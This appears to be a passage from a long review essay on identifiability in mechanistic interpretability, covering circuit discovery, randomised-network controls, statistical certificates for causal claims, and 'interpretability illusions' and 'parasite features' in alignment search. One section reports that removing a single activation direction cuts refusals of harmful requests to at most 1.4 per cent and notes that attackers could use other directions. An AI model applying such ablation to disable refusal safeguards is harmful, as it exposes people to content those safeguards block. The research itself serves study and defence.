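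The Pythia researchers changed the words but kept one discovery algorithm, one way of removing edges and one threshold for each model, whereas Mahale changed the method. A circuit that must work when the rest of the network is set to zero meets a different requirement from one that must work when the rest receives values from a corrupted input. Different circuits found under these two requirements are not necessarily samples from one class. Some of the variation may also be estimation error rather than non-identifiability.

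Mahale's circuits also differed greatly in size, ranging from 10 to 10,000 of 32,491 possible edges, with a third at the smallest size and more than a quarter at the largest. In the Pythia study, circuits from the same model had similar numbers of edges. A circuit of 10 edges can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1 per cent, even if the larger contains the smaller. Given the number of circuits at each size, about 47 per cent of all pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4 per cent, whichever edges they contained. The median overlap of 4 per cent is therefore largely a result of comparing circuits of very different sizes.

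The circuits also differed in faithfulness. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Mahale's circuits rose in accuracy with size, from 51 to 95 per cent. If a right answer means preferring the correct name to the other one, as is usual for this task, 51 per cent is little better than guessing, and a circuit that cannot do the task is hardly a rival explanation of how the network does it.

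The selection rule contributed to this. It rejected 78 per cent of settings that used sufficiency, which normally measures how well a circuit works alone. It rejected almost none that used comprehensiveness, which normally measures how much damage removing the circuit causes. As a result, more than half of the surviving circuits had been selected for the damage their removal caused.

Mahale's discovery methods, which score edges individually using gradients, probably mattered as well. In the Pythia study, circuits found by a method from the same family recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of accuracy in the four larger models, at sizes where ACDC's circuits recovered 79 to 99 per cent.

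Finally, the studies used different measures of functional similarity. The Pythia study mainly tested whether a circuit remained accurate under new conditions. Kappa measures whether two circuits make the same mistakes, and it can be zero even when both are very accurate. If each is right on 90 per cent of examples and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82 per cent (0.9² + 0.1²). This is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. Two such circuits might share the same core and fail on different examples because they lack different minor edges.

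*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports similar results. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. If kappa measured sameness of mechanism, circuits for words of different frequencies would be more alike in mechanism than repeated extractions for the same frequency. Kappa seems more likely to reflect mainly the errors introduced by cutting a circuit out of the network.

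These differences explain much of the conflict, but not all of it. When Mahale held the number of edges fixed and asked only whether early, middle or late layers dominated, the answers still differed on 27 per cent of pairs. Among circuits with exactly 2,000 edges, about the size of those from Pythia-1.4B, the full statements differed on 57 per cent of pairs. Two circuits with the same core could still produce different statements, because the program counts all the edges and a change in the minor ones might make late layers dominate instead of early ones. A defender of the one-mechanism view can accept this result, but she then has to describe what the whole class of circuits shares, because a single circuit won't be enough to identify the mechanism. Neither study shows that researchers using different methods would agree on that description.

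### An experiment that could decide

A better test would combine the two designs. Working at edge level and with one method of removing edges, researchers would extract circuits from one network using Mahale's range of settings, then keep only those of similar size that met a common standard of accuracy. They would run these circuits on the same new inputs and compare the full output distributions, not just right and wrong answers. They would also check whether each circuit reproduced the whole network's mistakes.

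If the circuits passed, the researchers would still have to find out whether the edges that differed were useless extras or substitutes for one another. Suppose circuits A and B share a core. The researchers could remove from the whole network the edges found only in A, then restore them and remove those found only in B, and finally remove both sets. If the network still performed the task after each removal, the extra edges would be by-products of the search. If it failed only when both sets were gone, A and B would contain alternative routes.

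Alternative routes might still carry out the same steps, as v2 and v3 do in the toy network, or they might carry out different steps, as v1 does compared with v2 and v4. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to swap intermediate values using alignment maps they had restricted in advance. They could first try the procedure on networks where the answer is known, using Sun and Toneva's hand-written algorithms. One network could contain a sorting route and a counting route, each sufficient for the task, and another could contain two copies of the sorting route. A suitable test would find two mechanisms in the first network and one in the second. If the test then grouped nearly all the faithful circuits from GPT-2 small together, the one-mechanism view would have strong support on the task those circuits perform. If it divided them into groups with different intermediate steps, Mahale's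 conclusion would hold even for faithful circuits.

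## The case that explanations need to be testable and useful, not unique

An experiment like that matters most to people who want to find the one mechanism a network really uses, while pragmatists ask only that explanations be testable and useful.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops this view in detail. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of a network, which researchers fit to measurements as they would any other statistical model. The best simplification depends on its purpose, so the paper denies that a network has a single correct explanation. But once a researcher states exactly what she wants to know, the best explanation no longer depends on her preferences.

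### Explanations as answers to questions

To state what she wants to know, the researcher makes three choices. She picks the questions the explanation has to answer and how much weight each one gets. A question might be what the network outputs on a certain input, or what it would output if someone set a certain neuron to zero. She also decides which explanations are admissible, such as circuits or linear probes, and how to measure the error when an explanation's answer differs from the network's. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

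L(e) = average, over questions q, of the error between the network's answer to q and e's answer to q

The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest L, ignoring differences the researcher declared irrelevant in advance, such as a rotation of the coordinates. The same network can therefore be identifiable under one task but not under another. IIA equals 1 − L when the questions are equally weighted interchange interventions, the admissible explanations are alignments between an algorithm and the network, and the error is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

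The paper's own example is a tiny network that receives one bit, X. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output therefore always equals X. There are four possible circuits, and each one sets the nodes outside it to zero and ignores any intervention on them. If X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, each circuit gives the wrong answer this often:

| Question | Neither node | A only | B only | Both nodes |
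|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output normally? | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What if A is set to 0? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| What if A is set to 1? | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| What if B is set to 0? | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| What if B is set to 1? | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If only the first question counts, three circuits tie with no errors. Choosing the smallest still leaves two, A alone and B alone. Swapping these nodes leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between the two circuits. If all five questions count equally, the average error is 0.7 for the circuit with neither node, 0.2 for A or B alone, and 0 for the circuit with both.

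As long as at least one explanation answers every question correctly, the number of perfect explanations can only fall as questions are added and rise as they are dropped. When several remain, the paper recommends reporting them all as a class instead of picking one.

### Four kinds of failure and two remedies

Researchers often say that an interpretability result is fragile without saying why. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four reasons:

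1. *Estimation error.* A different sample of inputs or a different random seed would have given a different explanation.
2. *Misspecification.* Even the best admissible explanation fits the network badly.
3. *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. *A mismatch between measurement and claim.* For example, a researcher shows that a linear probe can read a property from a layer, then claims that the network computes that property.

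Collecting more data reduces estimation error but does not resolve non-identifiability. In practice the failures occur together, and the disagreement Mahale found between analysis settings probably involves several of them.

Non-identifiability has two sources. One is *underspecification*, where the data are too weak to distinguish between the admissible explanations. Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe to a layer of 768 neurons using 300 sentences. The probe has more weights than there are sentences, so many probes can label all 300 correctly but may disagree about a new sentence. The paper's main remedy is to admit fewer explanations, for instance by penalising large weights or limiting how complex a probe can be.

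The other source is *overdetermination*, where several pathways in the network are each sufficient for the behaviour, as with nodes A and B. Intervening on each node helped there, but restricting the explanations to small circuits did not, because the ambiguity came from the network's own redundancy. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, a region in each half of its brain shows preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Comparing the two results showed that either half could maintain the plan and that the link between them could restore it, which silencing only one side would not have shown.

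The paper associates underspecification mainly with probes and other predictive methods, and overdetermination mainly with causal methods such as interchange interventions. This division is too simple, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a causal method can also need limits on what it admits.

### Comparing a network with random ones

The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some looked significant by chance. The paper uses "dead salmon" for an interpretability explanation that a full analysis finds in a system with no relevant mechanism. The alignments that Sutter and colleagues fitted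 to untrained networks are examples.

The proposed safeguard is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. The researcher calculates a score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. She then re-randomises the weights B times, repeats the whole analysis each time, and counts how many of the random networks score at least as high:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

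If none of 20 random networks does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 repetitions can be enough to reach the usual 5 per cent level.

The test ruled out some apparent discoveries made with probes. In one experiment, probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive or negative much better than guessing. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the randomised copies.

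A third experiment probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of named places. The researchers kept the model's word embeddings, the vectors with which it first represents each word, and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. A probe after the random layers explained about 38 per cent, while one after the trained layers explained slightly more than the embeddings alone. The difference between the trained and random layers was far too large to be chance, so the trained layers do add or preserve spatial information, but much of what a probe finds is already in the embeddings.

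The result depends on what the researcher randomises. Randomising everything except the embeddings tests what the later layers contribute, while randomising every weight tests whether training contributed anything. A network can fail the test and still contain the information. For example, the early and late layers of BERT contain information about parts of speech, but a probe can recover much of it from a random network too, because the words themselves carry that information.

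According to the paper, no dead salmons can remain after a test with fully randomised weights. This is slightly too strong, because a test at the 5 per cent level still lets through up to one in twenty of the results that are no better than random.

A more important limit is that the test compares a trained network with random ones, not one explanation with another. Two incompatible explanations of a trained network both pass if each fits far better than any explanation fits a random network. For example, the test would not have separated circuits A and B. Passing the test also doesn't show that the network uses the information a probe finds.

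### What a finite experiment can certify

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a finite number of interventions could establish a single claim about a network, rather than a complete explanation, and how much experimentation that would take. A *certificate* is a rule for deciding when to stop the experiment and assert the claim. Its error level, α, is the highest allowed probability of asserting a false claim, whatever the true mechanism is and however long the experiment runs.

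Whether a certificate is possible depends on the mechanisms that would make the claim false. For each of these, one can calculate how strongly an average intervention favours the true mechanism over the false one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two mechanisms give to the observed result. The researcher can choose the mix of interventions, but she has to plan for the false mechanism that is hardest to tell from the true one. The evidence per intervention against this hardest rival, under the best mix, is the *information distance*:

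D* = max over mixes of interventions of [min over falsifying mechanisms of the average KL per intervention]

(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because the false mechanisms may come arbitrarily close to the true one without reaching it.)

If D* is zero, the probability of certifying the claim is at most α, even when the claim is true and no matter how many interventions are made. He and colleagues give an example of two systems with identical inputs and outputs at a chosen delay. One is a recurrent network of four noisy units, and the other is a chain in which each unit copies the previous one. Integrated information, which measures how much of a system's influence over its own states disappears when it is cut at its weakest point, is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. An experiment limited to inputs and outputs at that delay can never certify that the recurrent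 network is integrated. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

interventions, where the logarithm is natural. He and colleagues also prove that a well-designed experiment approaches this minimum as α gets very small.

For example, suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of components succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, and the true rate is 92 per cent. The hardest false mechanism to rule out has a rate of exactly 90 per cent. The information distance is 0.92 × log(0.92/0.90) + 0.08 × log(0.08/0.10), or about 0.0024. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3, so the minimum is roughly 1,260 interventions. He and colleagues tested claims with this threshold in a small recurrent network, where the certificate had to find a successful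 set among 42 candidates:

| Success rate of the best set | Minimum average cost | Median cost of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |

Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the cost.

The certificate works like a series of bets. In a simplified version with one candidate set, the researcher starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the true rate is 95 per cent, not 90. Each success multiplies her stake by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, which halves it. If the true rate is 90 per cent or less, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches 20, she can assert that the true rate is above 90 per cent, with α = 0.05. With several candidates she divides the stake between them, and a single candidate that does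 well enough can raise the total to 20.

The more common practice is to measure each candidate on a fixed batch of prompts and report any that clears the threshold. In tests on six GPT-2-type models, with 100 prompts this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point in 38 per cent of trials, and with 2,000 prompts in 16 per cent. The certificates accepted no claims in 3,600 trials with false claims.

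### Networks with the same accuracy

He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of 1s read so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100 per cent accurate. To find out which units held the running answer, they used interchange interventions on six-digit sequences. After the third digit of one sequence (the base), they replaced the values of some hidden units with the values those units had at the same point in another sequence (the source). Suppose the base is 100010 and the source begins 110. Without the replacement, the network reads two 1s and should answer "even". If the copied units carry the running answer, it should instead answer "odd", as though it had read 110010, which has three 1s.

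The smallest set of units that achieved this more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. He and his colleagues call such a set a circuit. The set carries the answer, but the rest of the network keeps running during the test, so the set might not be able to do the task by itself.

This is good evidence that accuracy does not determine where a network stores a variable, but it compares different networks, so it does not show that any one of them has several explanations. The number of units also depends on the threshold. In one language model, the best pair of attention heads (the units that perform attention) succeeded on 95.8, 93.7, 94.4, 94.0 and 96.3 per cent of swaps at five points in the second half of training. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the smallest set that passed therefore went from two heads to three and back to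 two. If researchers report only the size of the set, a small change in score can look like a change of mechanism.

### Auditing language models

For larger models, nobody can list every set of heads in advance, so He and colleagues searched for promising sets in seven language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks each. They estimated each set's success rate in a pilot, then registered their claims, the candidate sets and the amount of testing they expected to need. They then ran the certificates, using new prompts for every intervention. Each claim was that some set of at most k heads succeeds more than a given percentage of the time. A set succeeded if copying its heads' outputs at the last word from a second prompt made the model prefer the second prompt's answer.

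They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions for each. In 89 per cent of these cases, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted. The three failures all involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98 per cent. The sets that the experiment tried most often had success rates of about 98.0 to 98.1 per cent, too close to the threshold to certify within the limit of 200,000 interventions.

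The guarantee applies to each claim separately, so a 5 per cent error level would by itself allow about 11 false certificates in 223 attempts. Every certified set also exceeded its threshold on fresh prompts, which is more reassuring.

But many of the 220 claims follow from others. For each model, task and threshold, He and colleagues registered one claim with the smallest k that had worked in the pilot and another with k + 1. If some set of at most three heads suffices, then some set of at most four does too, so about half the claims add no information once the others are certified. Claims with lower thresholds also often follow from claims with higher ones. The audits are better evidence that the method works, and that researchers can predict the resources it needs, than that researchers now know 220 separate facts about these models.

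### Some set or the only set

The claim "some set of at most three heads suffices" is *existential*, so a researcher needs to find only one such set to establish it. Other sets may also suffice, so finding one doesn't show that it is the only one. The claim that no smaller set suffices is *universal*, so she would have to rule out every smaller set. To show that a set of three is the only one of its size that suffices, she would have to rule out every other set of three.

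Qwen2.5 0.5B, a language model with 336 attention heads, illustrates the difference in resources needed. The model had to name a country's capital, and the threshold was 90 per cent.

| Claim | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Some set of at most three heads suffices | 100 |
| No single head suffices | 800 |
| No pair of heads suffices | 114,148 |
| Only one set of three heads suffices | at least 12.5 million (not attempted) |

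The last figure is an estimate. The model has about 6.27 million sets of three heads, and ruling out each set at this threshold takes at least two interventions with the method used for the universal claims. The first three claims together establish that the smallest sufficient set has exactly three heads, but they don't establish which three if several sets qualify.

Sometimes the set is unique, though even then it shows only where the computation happens. For five of the GPT-2 models, He and colleagues tested all 10,296 pairs of heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, and in each model exactly one pair of heads exceeded 90 per cent. For OpenAI's own GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set has three heads. It was the only sufficient set of three drawn from 14 preselected heads, but they did not test all 487,344 possible sets of three.

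The same distinction applies to a safety result. Language models trained to follow instructions usually refuse harmful requests, and earlier research suggested that refusal depends on a single direction in their internal activations. In each of five models, He and colleagues used 120 to 200 interventions to certify that removing a particular direction prevents refusals for more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. Removing it reduced refusals from between 65 and 91 per cent of 572 harmful requests to at most 1.4 per cent. They conclude that the refusals "depend on one direction", but they certified only that removing one particular direction is enough. Removing a different direction might work as well.

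A pragmatist who wants to know how easily someone could disable refusal needs to find only one direction that does it, even if ten exist. But if she wanted to protect the model by guarding that direction, she would need to know about the others, because an attacker could use one of them.

Certification also does not fix weaknesses in the claim. He and colleagues say that their method applies unchanged to learned subspaces. But if a researcher allowed any alignment map, she could get a valid certificate of high IIA for an algorithm the network does not use. The certificate protects her from being misled by a small sample, but she still has to decide whether the claim is worth certifying.

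### Questions that nobody tested

A realist will object that an explanation can succeed on the questions tested and still fail on others. In the small network with two copies of X, the circuit with only A matches the network's output on every ordinary input. An engineer who relied on it might switch off A to stop the behaviour, but B would keep the output the same. Similarly, when researchers ablate attention heads in language models, later components partly compensate, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount varies between inputs. An explanation that works on one set of prompts could therefore fail on another. The realist wants the true mechanism because knowing it would also let us correctly answer questions that nobody thought to test.

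The pragmatist can reply that wanting the true mechanism provides no evidence about it. If two explanations have passed every test so far, the realist doesn't know which to trust on new questions either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point when it calls identifiability "the empirical precondition for realist claims". The engineer's mistake was to test the explanation only on ordinary outputs and then rely on it for an intervention. If she had also tested what happens when A is switched off, she would have rejected the circuit before using it.

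Reporting the whole class of surviving explanations also helps her, because it shows where their predictions differ. The A circuit and the B circuit predict different results when A is set to 0, so that is the experiment to run next. Alice's and Bob's explanations of the XOR network always make the same predictions, so a pragmatist can accept both.

The pragmatic approach gives researchers a lot of freedom. A researcher could choose questions that favour the explanation she already prefers, and the paper concedes that its framework does not prevent this. The framework requires only that she report her choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. It also does not let her rely on usefulness alone, because a benchmark of practical usefulness can also produce dead salmons (spurious findings) if nobody compares the results with those from a random network.

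This reply works well when researchers can sample the questions that will matter. It is weaker for a model in public use, where people will enter prompts unlike any in the tests. The certificates for refusal, for example, apply only to requests drawn from a fixed collection. The paper acknowledges that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can differ arbitrarily on unseen data. So a pragmatist who has to rely on an explanation in unfamiliar cases has a practical reason to find out how many rivals remain, even if she doesn't care which is true.

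## Do linear alignment maps keep out false mechanisms?

Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not cover linear alignment maps, but even when the map is a rotation, a swap can succeed by a route the network never uses on its own. Researchers have known this since 2023 and disagree about whether it is a flaw.

### Two directions that work only together

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and combines them:

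h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h1 + 2 · h2 + 1 · h3 = x

The network copies its input x to its output through h3. The value h1 also equals x, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it is *disconnected* from the output. The value h2 could change the output, but it is *dormant*, meaning it stays the same (here 0) on every input.

With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h1 from the source gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Copying h2 changes nothing. Suppose the researcher instead rotates the coordinates so that one new axis runs diagonally between h1 and h2, and copies only the position along that axis. The source is 4 higher than the base in h1 and equal to it in h2, so the swap adds 2 to each. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

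A copying algorithm predicts this answer, and the output matches its prediction for every base and source, so the IIA is 1.00. But the swap did not change h3. It took the information from h1, where it does not affect the output, and changed the output through h2, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

### The illusion in GPT-2

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model has to track whether the giver was introduced first or second. Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that produce this information and heads in later layers that use it. The layer 8 MLP, a block that processes each position separately, sits between these two groups and had seemed to contribute almost nothing.

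Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this MLP and another in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every block adds its output. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's log-odds for the correct name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the log-odds favour the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the swap.

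| What the swap copies | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, one direction has a large effect although the whole state has almost none. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which cannot affect anything later in the network, eliminates most of that effect. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected in this sense, so there the researchers removed the part that three important later heads do not respond to, and the effect hardly changed.

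Makelov and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that the MLP result is a real discovery, with the MLP representing name position twice in two subspaces whose effects normally cancel. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. They also argue that nearly every MLP between two communicating components should contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all of these MLPs held a pair of cancelling representations.

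### What the reply disputes and what it concedes

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that inputs make activations vary along certain directions, and nothing in training prevents these directions from overlapping with ones that later layers ignore. A faithful representation may therefore have a disconnected part too.

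They illustrate this by applying the removal test to h3 in the copying network. Some combinations of h2 and h3 cancel in the output, so even h3 has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along it gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore classify h3 as illusory, although everyone accepts that direction.

The calculation is less damaging than it looks, because Makelov and colleagues define swaps along directions of unit length, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than that. After rescaling, the swap gives 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but this result does not support that. However, the rescaled test also gives 5 for the diagonal direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and the removal leaves only the part of any direction that lies along it. The test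 therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations here, although it did give different results for the two locations in GPT-2.

Nothing in the hidden layer of the copying network can distinguish the diagonal coordinate from h3. Setting the diagonal coordinate to zero changes the state to (x/2, −x/2, x) and the output to 0, and setting h3 to zero also makes the output 0. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation of the layer gives the diagonal the role of h3. Wu and colleagues describe the network as copying its input in two ways at once, as in x − x + x. The toy network therefore implements one algorithm with two equally good locations. To call the GPT-2 direction an illusion, Makelov and colleagues have to assume that an MLP and the residual stream are natural units that a re-description should not mix.

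Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of swaps, although the model does the task correctly about 92 per cent of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three contributions of this size would be enough to change the answer. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reasonably object that this shows only that some direction can make the model return the source's answer.

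They do concede that the effect will be common in MLPs. The remaining dispute is whether an alignment that works this way is false or merely unexpected. The copying network can't settle this, since both of its explanations describe the same algorithm.

### A gender neuron that seems to control verbs

*Parasite Features* considers an algorithm that no competent language model would follow. It uses a singular verb if the subject of a sentence is masculine and a plural verb if the subject is feminine, so it would continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

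Suppose an English model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Someone adds a neuron to one layer. Its activation is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. The same layer has a direction for number, and the model chooses a plural verb when the value along that direction is above zero. Both of the sentences above have a value of −0.5. Writing gender first and number second, the man sentence is at (−1, −0.5) and the woman sentence is at (1, −0.5).

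With the man sentence as the base and the woman sentence as the source, a swap along the diagonal between the two axes adds 1 to each coordinate. The new state is (0, 0.5), and the model continues with "are". Gender seems to control the verb, even though no other part of the model has access to the gender neuron.

Even without neurons added for this purpose, real models have some directions that separate inputs by gender and others that influence verbs. *Parasite Features* calls these *discriminative* and *steering* directions. An alignment has found a *parasite feature* if it uses a difference along a discriminative direction to move the state along a steering direction when the model itself does not connect the two.

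In the 2023 illusion, the steering direction was dormant, whereas here the number direction is active in ordinary sentences. The discriminative direction need not be disconnected either, since a model needs the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she". The alignment also joins two separate concepts, while both directions in GPT-2's MLP concerned name position, so the resulting explanation is much easier to call false. The problem is also harder to detect from the activations, because there may be no disconnected part to remove and the state after the swap may resemble one that some plural sentence produces naturally.

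### Rotations and more general linear maps

Any linear map that swaps one coordinate changes the base state h_b, given a source state h_s, in the same way:

new state = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w

Here r is the direction along which the map measures the difference between the two runs, and w is the direction in which it moves the base. For a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector, but for a general linear map they can point in different directions, and the map can amplify the movement.

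Suppose singular sentences were at −2 on the number direction instead of −0.5. The man and woman sentences still differ by 2 in gender. A rotation can raise the number value by at most 1, to −1, when its axis is at 45 degrees, so the verb stays singular. A general linear map can measure gender alone and move the state along the number direction by 1.5 times the gender difference. This raises the number value by 3, to 1, and the verb becomes plural.

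*Parasite Features* proves that a linear map of this kind exists if the two directions exist and inputs of the same class lie close enough together. Suppose the model reliably uses a plural verb above 0.5 and a singular one below −0.5, and the gender values are always at least 1 away from zero. To move a state from −2 past 0.5, the swap has to add more than 2.5. Any man and woman differ by at least 2 in gender, so an amplification slightly above 1.25 is enough. But the algorithm also says that a swap between two sentences about women should change nothing, so the same amplification must not move the state by 1.5 or more, the distance to the singular threshold. Both requirements can hold if no two sentences about women, and no two about men, differ by 1.2 or more in gender. In general, the condition is

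gap / spread > (largest steering value + steering threshold) / (2 × discriminative margin)

In the example, the condition is 1.5 / spread > (2 + 0.5) / (2 × 1). It does not require the model to connect gender with verbs.

A second theorem covers rotations, which cannot amplify and so admit a parasite feature only if the discriminative margin is larger than the sum of the largest steering value and the threshold. The example with −2 fails this requirement because its margin is 1 and the sum is 2.5. Rotations therefore admit fewer parasite features than general linear maps, but they still admit some.

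### The search in trained models

In the experiments, the researchers used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole hidden state and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, which can stretch that plane. The researchers swapped the first coordinate.

On the gender algorithm, this map had strong effects in Pythia-1B, stronger than a rotation's, and the researchers repeated the search in two other models. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, swaps multiplied the odds of the verb the algorithm required by about 17 with the wider map and about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the figure was about 12 with either map, and the rotation did slightly better in most layers. The wider class includes every rotation, so the rotation's advantage in those layers must come from training. The researchers leave open whether the rotation found a parasite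 feature in GPT-2 medium, but it is hard to see what else it could have found, since the algorithm is false. These figures are average changes in odds and don't show how often the preferred verb changed. For comparison, the wider map multiplied the odds by about 74 in Pythia-1B when the researchers aligned it with genuine number agreement.

The other main experiment concerns an algorithm that a model might actually use. To add 27 and 64, one can add the units, record whether to carry a one, and then add the tens. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not. Replacing the base's carry variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. A published benchmark had treated this variable as plausible for Llama 3.1 8B, which gets more than 99 per cent of such sums right. No rotation could align the model with the variable, but the wider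 map could, most successfully in layer 20.

Three further results suggest that this alignment was parasitic. First, the researchers moved hidden states to many points in the map's two-dimensional plane and recorded the answers. The original sums all lay in a region where the answer did not change. Sums with a carry differed from those without one along one diagonal, but changing the answer by ten required moving along the other. For genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

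Next, they removed the two dimensions from the model. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after removing random pairs of dimensions. If the model had depended on this plane to determine when to carry, it should have got many more sums wrong. Later layers might have compensated, as the researchers note, so this is good evidence, but not proof, that the model did not depend on the plane.

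The most persuasive result is a control in which the same kind of map was trained to make the carry variable change the answer by an amount other than 10, such as 3. Accuracy was at least 96.6 per cent for every amount from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition adds 3 when there is a carry, so the map's success with 10 is almost no evidence of how Llama adds.

These results don't show that Llama lacks a carry variable. The removal test covered only two dimensions in one layer, and *Parasite Features* acknowledges that the model may store the variable non-linearly. The verdict is also less certain than for gender and verb number, because carrying a one and adding ten are related in the data. The paper defines a parasite feature as a link between "causally independent" directions, but it doesn't formally define that term and gives only conditions that should usually be enough for independence.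 One condition is that the two concepts are unrelated in the training data, which is true of gender and verb number. For the carry, the paper had to rely on the geometry and the controls instead.

### Which checks would have caught them

False mechanisms can also pass tests on new inputs. The GPT-2 direction kept its effect on sentences with unfamiliar names, objects, places and templates. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, Llama read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and then judged the overall sentiment. The false algorithm made sentiment depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food. On test sentences with new nouns and adjectives, swaps between the two categories made the judgement required by the false algorithm about 37 times more likely relative to the other judgement. The alignment had learned a general connection that the model did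 not use.

Swaps that should make no difference are more revealing. In the same experiment, swapping between two subjects of the same category should have left the judgement unchanged, but it shifted the odds by a factor of more than four. A researcher who tested only swaps between categories would have missed this failure.

Another check compares the effect of copying only the part of the state along the learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Suppose a new input moves the hidden state by (1, 0), but only the second coordinate affects the output. Copying the whole state has no effect. Copying only the part along the diagonal (1, 1) moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and raises the output by 0.5. The remaining part, (0.5, −0.5), would lower the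 output by the same amount. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part has a larger effect than the whole only when the rest has the opposite effect.

This comparison exposes the MLP direction in GPT-2 (46.7 per cent against −8 per cent). It should also expose the gender alignment, because "man" and "woman" are both singular, so copying the whole state from one to the other should leave the verb singular. It is less useful for the carry variable. Copying the whole state from 18 + 11 would probably bring over much of that sum besides the carry, so it is not a fair standard for a swap that should change only the tens digit.

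An excess does not prove that a mechanism is false either. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful also exceeded the whole state, at 140.7 per cent against 123.6 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses at most of the places they tested inside language models when they trained distributed alignment search with its usual objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they changed only the objective, to aim for the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. So part of the problem comes from how researchers train a map, whatever its class. A false direction may also show no excess. In the copying network, the diagonal and the whole state both give exactly 5.

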